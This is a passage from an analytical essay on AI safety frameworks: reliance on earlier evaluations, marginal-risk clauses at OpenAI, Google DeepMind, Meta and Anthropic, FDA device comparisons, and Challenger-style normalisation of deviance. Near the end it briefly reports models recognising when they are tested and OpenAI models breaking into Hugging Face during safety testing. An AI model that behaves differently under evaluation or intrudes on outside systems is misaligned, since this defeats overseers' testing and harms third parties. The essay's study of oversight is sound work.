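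The European chapter restricts both. It lets scores rise only slightly, and it requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment. In the example, B skipped outside evaluation. The chapter describes skipped duties as exempted parts of the full process, which implies that B hasn't completed it and can't serve as C's reference model. However, the chapter doesn't say this explicitly, and a developer could argue that B completed every part that applied to it. The AI Office could settle the point with brief guidance.

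The exception for models already on the market in July 2025 is even weaker, because a chain can start from a model that nobody has assessed under the chapter. The exception will matter less over time, since a new model can rely on one from 2025 only if the new model scores about the same or lower.

### The case for relying on earlier tests

Testing takes time and scarce expertise. The European chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and it lists four risks that every developer must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A single team testing for these one at a time would need 16 weeks, longer than the gap between Anthropic's recent top models. Several teams can work at once, but qualified outside evaluators are hard to find. The chapter lets developers go without them if they searched early and found nobody suitable.

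Repeating the tests too often can also make them worse. Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements until October 2024, when the interval became six months. Anthropic found that the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. OpenAI faces the same pressure because it can now improve its models with less training and so releases them more often. In response, it runs automated tests on every covered model and periodically checks those tests with deeper studies.

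New tests would add little for some models. A developer that stores the same weights at lower precision, for example, knows nearly everything about the resulting model in advance. A month of a virologist's time would be better spent testing a model that can do something new. The argument for skipping tests is strongest when a model is weaker than its reference, and weakest for a developer's most capable model, which by definition no earlier model of its own matches. The European chapter requires scores no higher than the reference model's, which mostly limits the exemption to cases where it is justified.

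### Medical devices approved by comparison

American regulators have judged medical devices by comparison with earlier ones for half a century. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more devices already legally on the market, known as predicates. The much rarer alternative, premarket approval, is meant for high-risk products and requires evidence about the new device itself. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites 13,199 submissions for low- and medium-risk devices through the 510(k) route between 2003 and 2007, of which the FDA cleared 90%. In the same years, the FDA considered 217 original applications for premarket approval.

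In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one implant back through its predicates, and through the predicates of those. They found 95 devices in its ancestry. The implant belonged to the ASR range made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. About 93,000 people worldwide received an ASR implant between July 2003 and its recall in August 2010, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Some of the implants came loose, damaged the surrounding tissue or released cobalt and chromium into the body. Joint registries, which record how implants perform over the years, helped to reveal the problem. (The figure of 93,000 covers many countries, so the FDA's clearance accounts for only some of these patients.)

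Equivalence to an earlier device, or predicate, is reassuring only if the predicate was safe. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg point out that many predicates were never assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some are no longer used because of poor clinical results. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* describes the same weakness in another family of products. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two of them dated from before 1976, and the FDA's website has no information on their safety. Summaries for six others were missing, although the law requires them. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details, and none presented clinical data.

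The Institute of Medicine, an adviser to the US government, reviewed the whole 510(k) route in 2011 at the FDA's request. It concluded that clearance generally doesn't evaluate safety and effectiveness, and can't be made to while the standard is equivalence to an earlier device. It didn't conclude that most of the devices were unsafe, but it advised the FDA to design a replacement for the route, which the FDA kept.

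Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 examined whether the choice of predicate is related to later recalls. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues traced the predicates and descendants of 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for products likely to cause grave harm or death. The researchers found that 44.1% of the devices had used predicates with Class I recalls of their own, and 48.1% later served as predicates themselves. ScienceBlog reports that devices based on recalled predicates were more than six times as likely to have a Class I recall as those whose predicates had none. FDA rules allow manufacturers to use recalled predicates, and only Congress can change that.

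The second study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) by Everhart and colleagues, compared the predicates of a much wider set of 510(k) devices. Devices that cited several predicates were more likely to be recalled, perhaps because familiar parts can fail in new ways when combined. In Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), Karaca-Mandic, one of the researchers, defends the 510(k) route for encouraging innovation and competition but calls for more guidance on devices with several predicates.

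Neither study proves that a bad predicate causes a recall, since the same manufacturer or a difficult type of product may explain both. Recall rates vary widely between fields. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of plastic surgery devices cleared through the 510(k) route between 2008 and 2023 were recalled, compared with 11.4% of all other devices cleared that way in the same period.

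The overall record is also better than the hip implant suggests. For devices that came to market between 2008 and 2017, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* reports a 12.6% chance of recall within nine years after 510(k) clearance and a 32.0% chance after premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures are 0.9% and 5.8%. These results suggest that comparing a device with an earlier one works tolerably well for ordinary products. They don't show that comparison is the safer method, because the products that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with.

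Serious recalls were disproportionately common among devices that were supposed to get a full review. Of 113 recalls in the FDA's most serious category between 2005 and 2009, the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* attributes 80 to devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Thirteen of those 80 (16%) involved high-risk devices, which made up only about 2.5% of 510(k) submissions between 2003 and 2007. High-risk devices would account for a disproportionate share of serious recalls under any system, but these had entered the market by a route not intended for them.

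### From implants to AI models

A better AI model is often more dangerous, which isn't usually true of a better hip implant, so a rule that allows gradual improvement in AI also allows gradual increases in danger. The European ceiling on benchmark scores addresses this, and no such ceiling applies to medical devices. But benchmarks measure only the abilities that somebody thought to test, so two models can match on all of them and still differ in a way that matters. This is less of a problem for implants, which have a narrow purpose and whose makers know roughly how they can fail.

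There is also far less evidence about AI than about devices. The study of devices from 2008 to 2017 drew on 5,362 recalls. Only a few dozen frontier models have been released, too few to calculate how often a model fails because its reference model was unsafe. AI has no counterpart to the joint registries, and criminals who use a model to break into a network have reason to hide it.

The problem of recalled predicates does carry over, and the European chapter handles it better than American device law. Under the chapter, a model whose risks turn out to be unacceptable can no longer serve as a reference, and the developer has to look again at every model that relied on it. ASR implants were recalled seven years after their introduction. A developer with a new model every ten weeks could release more than 30 in that time, so it needs good records of which models depend on which.

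The findings on multiple predicates suggest another gap in the chapter, which treats each risk separately. A developer could compare a new model with one reference model for cyberattacks and with another for loss of control. The new model might hack no better than the first and act no more independently than the second, but combine the two abilities in a way that neither did. The chapter guards against this only by requiring the developer to consider whether the new model creates materially different scenarios for harm.

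Even a full assessment at the start of a chain doesn't guarantee safety. In a statement from UCSF (2013), Redberg warned that premarket approval doesn't always involve randomised trials. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices and found that little of what regulators knew before approval was associated with later recalls, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. The researchers concluded that monitoring after release is critical. The European chapter keeps the developer's own monitoring of a "similarly safe" model but drops free access for independent evaluators, who might notice what the developer missed.

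*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls were uncommon but came soon after clearance, mostly for products that nobody had validated clinically. As a remedy, it suggests clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Anthropic's 2024 rule similarly let the company rely on an old assessment for no more than six months' worth of changes, however little a model seemed to have improved.

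## When a new model is judged by what rivals have released

A developer can also compare its new model with what other companies have released to assess its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that from existing models and tools. If a rival is selling a model that helps people break into computer networks, a developer may argue that releasing a similar one changes little, because anyone determined to misuse it could use the rival's model instead.

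### A sound use of the idea

Marginal risk became prominent in a debate about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some researchers warned that these models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and others replied that the internet already contained it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers can reach opposite conclusions from such facts if they don't specify what the models add.

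Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst describes the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk that exists without open-weight models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

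They also tried the method on two kinds of misuse. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open-weight models let someone without those skills produce pictures of a specific person. For automated searches for software flaws, they found a low marginal risk, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. For this second finding, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws put the second assumption in doubt, which shows that an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

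The basic reasoning is still sound. If a model only repeats what is in an encyclopaedia, withholding it deprives honest users without protecting anyone. But Kapoor and colleagues didn't offer their method as a complete way to decide on releases. It doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses marginal risk to decide how closely a developer should check an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Under the framework, a model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them should get standard tests, and one well below them needs only simplified checks.

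These categories move as closed models improve. In two years, a model well below the best closed ones could be more dangerous than any model today and still qualify for the lightest checks. Tse and colleagues guard against this with fixed red lines, at which a developer must suspend the release whatever else is on the market. They also ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, because small increases in risk can compound.

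### Choosing what to compare with

Suppose a group of amateurs trying to make a dangerous chemical has a 2% chance of success with a search engine, 6% with the best model already available, and 7% with a new model. The new model adds one percentage point over the available model and five points over the search engine, making success three and a half times as likely as with the search engine. A developer deciding on this one release needs the one-point figure, but anyone judging how dangerous AI has become needs the five-point figure.

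The first figure also depends on whether attackers can actually use the older model. If classifiers block most dangerous requests to it, an equally capable model without classifiers adds much more risk than a comparison of test scores suggests. The older model's developer may also withdraw it, but an open-weight model released because it was no more dangerous would remain in circulation.

A fixed baseline avoids these problems because it doesn't move when new models come out. OpenAI uses one in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model meets if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Dangerous releases by rivals don't move OpenAI's model further from that threshold, but they can still affect the safeguards that OpenAI requires once its model reaches it.

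### How three developers can triple the risk

Imagine three developers, A, B and C, that each release a model every three months. They take turns, so one model comes out each month. Under the rule all three follow, a new model may carry up to 5% more risk than the most dangerous model on the market. At the start, that model has a risk of 100.

| Month | Developer | Risk of the new model | Increase over the most dangerous existing model | Increase since the start |
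|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | B | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | C | 116 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | A | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 12 | C | 180 | 5% | 80% |
| 15 | C | 208 | 5% | 108% |
| 24 | C | 323 | 5% | 223% |

Each release adds only 5% to the risk, so no developer breaks the rule, but the risk still doubles in 15 months and more than triples in two years. Competition speeds up the increase, since a single developer that compared each quarterly release with its own previous model would need 15 releases, or nearly four years, to double the risk.

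Comparing a new model with rivals' models also hides how much riskier it is than the developer's own previous model. A's second model is 16% riskier than its first, so it would fail the 10% limit on each step in the earlier example. It passes here because A compares it with C's model.

Marginal risk can be close to zero for every developer while total risk is high. Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous models, and an attacker could use either one. Withdrawing both models would remove the danger, but if only one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds almost no risk.

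### The slippery-slope objection and the reply

Raman and colleagues, of UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, accept that developers can learn something by comparing a new model with existing ones, but object to making this the only comparison. They argue that with more investment and more models every year, using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk, as it does in the table. Many models in circulation also lack adequate safeguards, so a developer free to choose any of them for comparison can justify almost any release.

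They object most strongly to this for open-weight models, because nobody can take those back. Letting a developer release one based on a comparison with its previous model would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They recommend also measuring how much better people do with a model than without any AI.

The usual reply is that one developer's restraint changes little if the others go ahead. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This is its stated reason for no longer promising to keep its models' risk acceptable regardless of what rivals do.

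The example partly supports this reply. If A stops releasing models and B and C carry on as before, the risk still doubles, but in month 23 instead of month 15. People could use those eight months to repair software or prepare other defences, though A would lose customers and influence.

The reply doesn't help the developer with the most dangerous model, who has no equally dangerous rival model to point to. It also assumes that rivals would act the same way whatever the developer decided. In the example, each release raises the limit for the next developer, so A's release allows B to release a riskier model than it otherwise could. Only a limit that all three developers accepted would stop the increase.

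### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, OpenAI included a clause on marginal risk in its new Preparedness Framework. The clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to those that OpenAI has promised. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards that it requires in that area, on these conditions:

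- It assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) gathered reactions the next day in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, said the clause pointed to a race to the bottom and that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology had a broader worry about the new framework, saying it would be troubling if companies gave certain risks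 lower priority just as their systems were getting close to them.

Critics focused on a sentence in OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which the company said it "may adjust our requirements". The next sentence set conditions that partly answer the critics. Because OpenAI must remain stricter than the rival, several companies with the same clause couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another. Their safeguards could fall towards the level of the weakest on the market, but not below it.

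OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards a lot. If its filters stopped 99 out of 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50, the third condition would allow OpenAI to stop only 51. The first condition is supposed to prevent such a large drop, but it offers less protection the weaker the rival's safeguards are. Attackers who can easily misuse the rival's model have little need for OpenAI's, so OpenAI could conclude that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't add much to the overall risk.

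OpenAI also considers rivals in ordinary release decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of their safeguards. The clause's three conditions don't apply to this judgement.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the company more freedom. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It may consider factors such as what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that the marginal risk of its own release is "likely low". The framework doesn't require the company to confirm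 this comparison rigorously, disclose that it relied on it or remain stricter than its rivals.

Google DeepMind may also consider its protection against theft of the weights adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. Several companies with equally poor security could all pass this test by comparing themselves with one another.

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The September 2025 version dropped this warning but kept the milder point that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies use them.

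Under the April 2026 version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, from Meta and other companies, to anticipate risks and choose safeguards. The framework has no clause that allows weaker safeguards after a rival's release, but rivals' models can affect Meta's uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. The control group in these studies may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. As existing models improve, the control group does better, and a new model appears to add less.

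In another respect, Meta has moved away from marginal risk. Its main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and is now whether it would "substantially contribute to" one. A company could argue that a model that only duplicates a rival's doesn't uniquely enable anything, but would find it much harder to argue that such a model can't substantially contribute to an attack.

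### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic allows itself to use marginal risk but has to explain how it did so. By its definition, a marginal risk analysis argues that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Extra requirements apply to a Risk Report if Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and bases its decision to go ahead partly on marginal risk. The report must then also cover:

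- what Anthropic knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or developing more capable ones
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, and the policy doesn't define "a major role". A report that relies less on marginal risk could include all the extra material and still need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

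Anthropic must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. For each threat, Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks it has identified. If Anthropic and a rival sold equally dangerous models, Anthropic couldn't just report that withdrawing its own would make little difference, but would also have to describe the danger. Readers could then see the total risk rising from one report to the next, as in the example of the three developers, although the policy doesn't set a level at which Anthropic must stop.

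Anthropic has made three further commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross it if, for example, it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do | Will it delay its models if necessary? |
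|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
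| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if it is level with several competitors and one of them is careless. Yet that is when a company is most likely to argue that its model adds little marginal risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the table too, but doesn't promise to.

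No developer is publicly known to have weakened its safeguards under any of these provisions. OpenAI would have to announce that it had used its clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it had not yet faced the situation it was preparing for, in which a careful company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards. Google DeepMind, however, could rely on a comparison with rivals in an ordinary release decision without outsiders finding out.

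## How people and organisations get used to larger steps

After a new model is compared with its predecessor or a rival, somebody must still decide how much danger is acceptable, and their standard can change over successive releases. The best-studied example of such a change comes from NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA used written launch criteria and held a formal review before every flight, and its engineers had known for years about the fault that destroyed the shuttle.

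### The O-ring record

Two rocket boosters helped to lift the space shuttle off the ground. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that when it did, both reacted by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

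| Date | What happened | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | Left the damage out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | After new tests, managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once pressure rose | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
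| February 1984 | Gas eroded main rings in two joints | Accepted that some erosion might happen on future flights |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past main rings and heated a backup | Judged the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | A main ring near a nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup eroded too | Imposed a "launch constraint" in July, then waived it for every later flight |

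From 1984, the booster managers had a numerical argument for continuing to fly. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held the pressure. That left a margin of about 5%, but nobody had set this limit before the damage appeared. The calculation also assumed that the main ring would seal. On the April 1985 flight, a main ring failed to seal and eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum.

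The launch constraint was the closest thing NASA had to a capability threshold. Under the rules of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, a serious problem blocked further launches until engineers had resolved it or had good reason to conclude that it wouldn't happen on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed the constraint and could also waive it. He waived it for seven launches in a row, ending with Challenger's final launch.

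Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the flight review and checking that they were "within our experience base". Each damaged ring enlarged that base, so the check became easier to pass as the damage got worse. Commissioner Hotz suggested that NASA's criteria for flight had risen along with its experience of erosion. Mulloy agreed that this was so in the case where the main ring had failed to seal.

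The constraint then almost disappeared from the records. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell said he had been told to. On 23 January, five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. Nobody had raised it as an open constraint at Challenger's flight review.

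The criteria did make engineers inspect the boosters and record what they found, and the records clearly linked damage to cold. On the night before Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. By the Commission's count, rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or colder and on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

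All 24 earlier flights had returned safely. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a disaster risk of up to about 12% per flight.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years reading NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which describes what she called the normalisation of deviance. An organisation sees something unexpected, decides after a review that it is acceptable, and then treats it as normal. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the decisions made sense to the people making them. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so another one wasn't alarming. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. They attributed some of the worst results to freak conditions. Thiokol, for example, described the weather before the January 1985 launch as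 the worst temperature change in Florida's history.

Managers learned to accept the damage, which eventually became so common that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted. Problems with the nozzle rings rose from 12% of flights to 56%, and then to 88%, as NASA increased the air pressure it used to test the joints for leaks. The test helped cause the damage because the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Managers knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because it gave a more reliable test.

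According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, she found that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they knew to be at risk. The Commission did identify one breach, because Marshall apparently hadn't reported launch constraints to the next level of management as required. But most of the steps in the table were signed, official decisions. An AI developer could likewise follow every procedure in its safety framework and still become steadily more tolerant of danger, if the procedures let it decide each time what counts as acceptable.

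### Structural secrecy

Vaughan describes NASA's four-level flight review as open and adversarial, yet it never stopped the launches. She explains this by structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight, even if nobody conceals anything. Senior reviewers relied on the booster team for both the data and the analysis. When the team concluded that the erosion was acceptable, it passed that conclusion up with the evidence, and the next review started from there.

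NASA's safety office depended on the agency for its money and authority and couldn't run independent tests. An outside panel was more independent, but it visited infrequently and seldom heard about a problem unless NASA's engineers had already called it serious. The Presidential Commission was surprised to find that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call on the night before the launch.

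The Commission and Vaughan disagree about how much senior people knew. The Presidential Commission concluded that those who decided to launch were unaware of the recent O-ring problems and of Thiokol's initial advice not to launch below 53°F. Vaughan replies that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, and that the problem was how they defined the risk. A briefing at NASA headquarters in August 1985 supports her. It listed every earlier case of erosion and called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical", but also advised that flying was safe if the joints passed certain checks.

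The leaders of an AI company who make the final release decision are in a similar position when they read a summary by the team that ran the tests. (Zhu draws on structural secrecy to study a different problem, the way developers describe changes to their frameworks.)

NASA reformed its reviews after Challenger, yet in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Foam had been falling off for years, and engineers had come to regard it as a maintenance matter rather than a danger to the flight. The investigating board, which Vaughan worked for, found the same pattern as in the Challenger case. Some of the reforms had never taken full effect, and budget cuts had undone others. Each safe return also strengthened the belief that shuttle flights were routine, which made it easier to justify cutting safety staff. Reforms adopted after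 an accident may therefore need protection from being weakened during the long run of successes that follows.

### Experiments on gradual change

Experiments can show whether people judge the same evidence differently when it arrives gradually rather than all at once, which historical cases can't. But experiments on gradual change vary greatly in quality.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies of how people's categories change. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some students. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while the others stayed consistent. Later studies found the same shift when the researchers warned participants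 about the change, told them to be consistent or paid them to be. In another, people acting as an ethics board judged 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, participants started to reject ambiguous ones that they would have passed before.

Habituation to AI would mean that alarming results seem less alarming as they become more common. Levari and colleagues tested an increase in frequency only once, by making blue dots more common, and participants then called fewer dots blue. They didn't repeat this with the ethics proposals. When they made blue dots rarer instead, gradual and sudden changes had the same effect, so the finding concerns what people have recently seen, not the size of the steps.

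Whether people flag more or less when something becomes rare depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most research on visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare. An evaluator who reads thousands of harmless transcripts might become oversensitive to mild problems or miss a serious one.

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment that best matches a series of releases. In it, 76 people approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar of pennies, which always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the rest, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52% and the other group 24%. In a second study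 with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%.

Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but each approval had a 10% chance of being checked, with a $5 fine if the estimate was badly wrong. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents and cost 50 cents in expected fines. This incentive was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

But this result isn't reliable. Harvard found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies, and revoked her tenure in 2025. Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, records that she was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the 2009 paper and that Bazerman never had the raw data. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote there that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, that it hadn't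 confirmed the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues studied people's own misconduct in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of their four experiments, in which 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. One group could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round, a second got nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third got 25 cents, then $1, then $2.50. Students whose pay rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others. The researchers suggest that people find small misdeeds easy to excuse, then use the same excuses for larger ones. In another experiment, asking people to think about risks and bad outcomes just before they could cheat prevented the cheating.

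This is weak evidence about AI releases. Each group had only about two dozen students, and releasing a model isn't a misdeed that the developer has to excuse. Professionals may also behave differently. *Why financial executives do bad things* found that executives were willing to misreport earnings under a finance chief who set a friendly tone, whether or not smaller indiscretions had come first. Auditors who evaluated the executives' decisions didn't react to the gradual escalation either. The experiments support the idea that people's standards depend on what they have seen recently, but they don't establish that expert reviewers will accept a danger because it arrived in small steps.

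### Unusual weather and frozen lakes

Stronger evidence of shifting standards comes from outside the laboratory. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used more than two billion social media posts from the United States to compare how much people talked about the weather with how unusual the temperature was for their county and the time of year. People remarked on unusual temperatures at first, but less and less as these recurred. They estimated that people judge what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier, so a temperature that would have been extraordinary two generations ago can pass without comment if it has been common for a few years.

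The posts also showed that people had got used to extreme temperatures without becoming better at coping with them. Even after people had stopped mentioning the weather, the mood of their posts was still worse in extreme temperatures. If they had adapted by buying air conditioners or changing their routines, the extremes should have bothered them less.

A clear threshold may make gradual change easier to see. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 799 people. Some saw a town's winter temperatures over several decades, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The underlying trend was the same, but those who saw the lake data thought the climate had changed more, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a moderate difference. The researchers attribute this to yes-or-no data creating an illusion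 of a sudden shift from a time when the lake froze to a time when it didn't.

A capability threshold similarly turns a rising score into an event. A headline that a model has reached the Critical level is likely to get more attention than one about its score rising from 68 to 71. A threshold could therefore counteract the tendency to overlook small steps, if the developer announces that a model has crossed it.

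Reporting only whether a model has reached a threshold could also have the opposite effect before the threshold is crossed. The imaginary developer with its threshold at 70 would report "not reached" for Model 1, which scores 10, and again for Model 6, which scores 60. Readers who saw only those words would think nothing had changed. People get repeated hints of a trend from a lake that freezes in some winters and not in others, but a series of models may cross a threshold only once. Developers can avoid the problem by publishing the scores alongside the verdict.

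People may also notice a change and not act on it. Liu and colleagues measured how large people thought the change was, not what they would give up to stop it. NASA's launch constraint was a clear yes-or-no signal, but the manager who had imposed it waived it seven times. A threshold can counter inattention, but it can't stop the people who see the signal from making an exception.

### Less time for outside testers

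There is little direct evidence of growing tolerance inside AI companies, and most of it comes from people who test the models. In July 2026, some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Under the European code, the suggested minimum is usually 20 business days.

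The testers' access was also limited because several often had to share a single connection to the model with a cap on use, so they quickly ran out of requests and couldn't finish large tests. Harder tests were also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, which made good results harder to interpret.

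Like NASA's own safety office, the testers depend on the organisations they are supposed to check. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester who complains about a three-day window may not be invited back. If that risk keeps testers quiet, the short window can become normal.

Still, shorter tests don't prove that anyone has become used to danger. Competition, a faster release schedule or a shortage of computing power could each shorten tests even if people were as worried as ever. Axios doesn't say how many testers lost time or which models were affected. Stronger evidence would be a company justifying a three-day test on the grounds that the last one had turned out fine.

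There is also a case for doing some of the testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. The week before the Axios report, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while undergoing safety testing. Shortening the test just before release would matter less if outsiders could examine models throughout training, but without that access it would only reduce the amount of testing.

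### Telling habituation from learning

People who become less worried after 20 releases may be right. OpenAI was learning from experience when it concluded that it had been too cautious over GPT-2, because it had warned of misuse and then seen no strong evidence of it.

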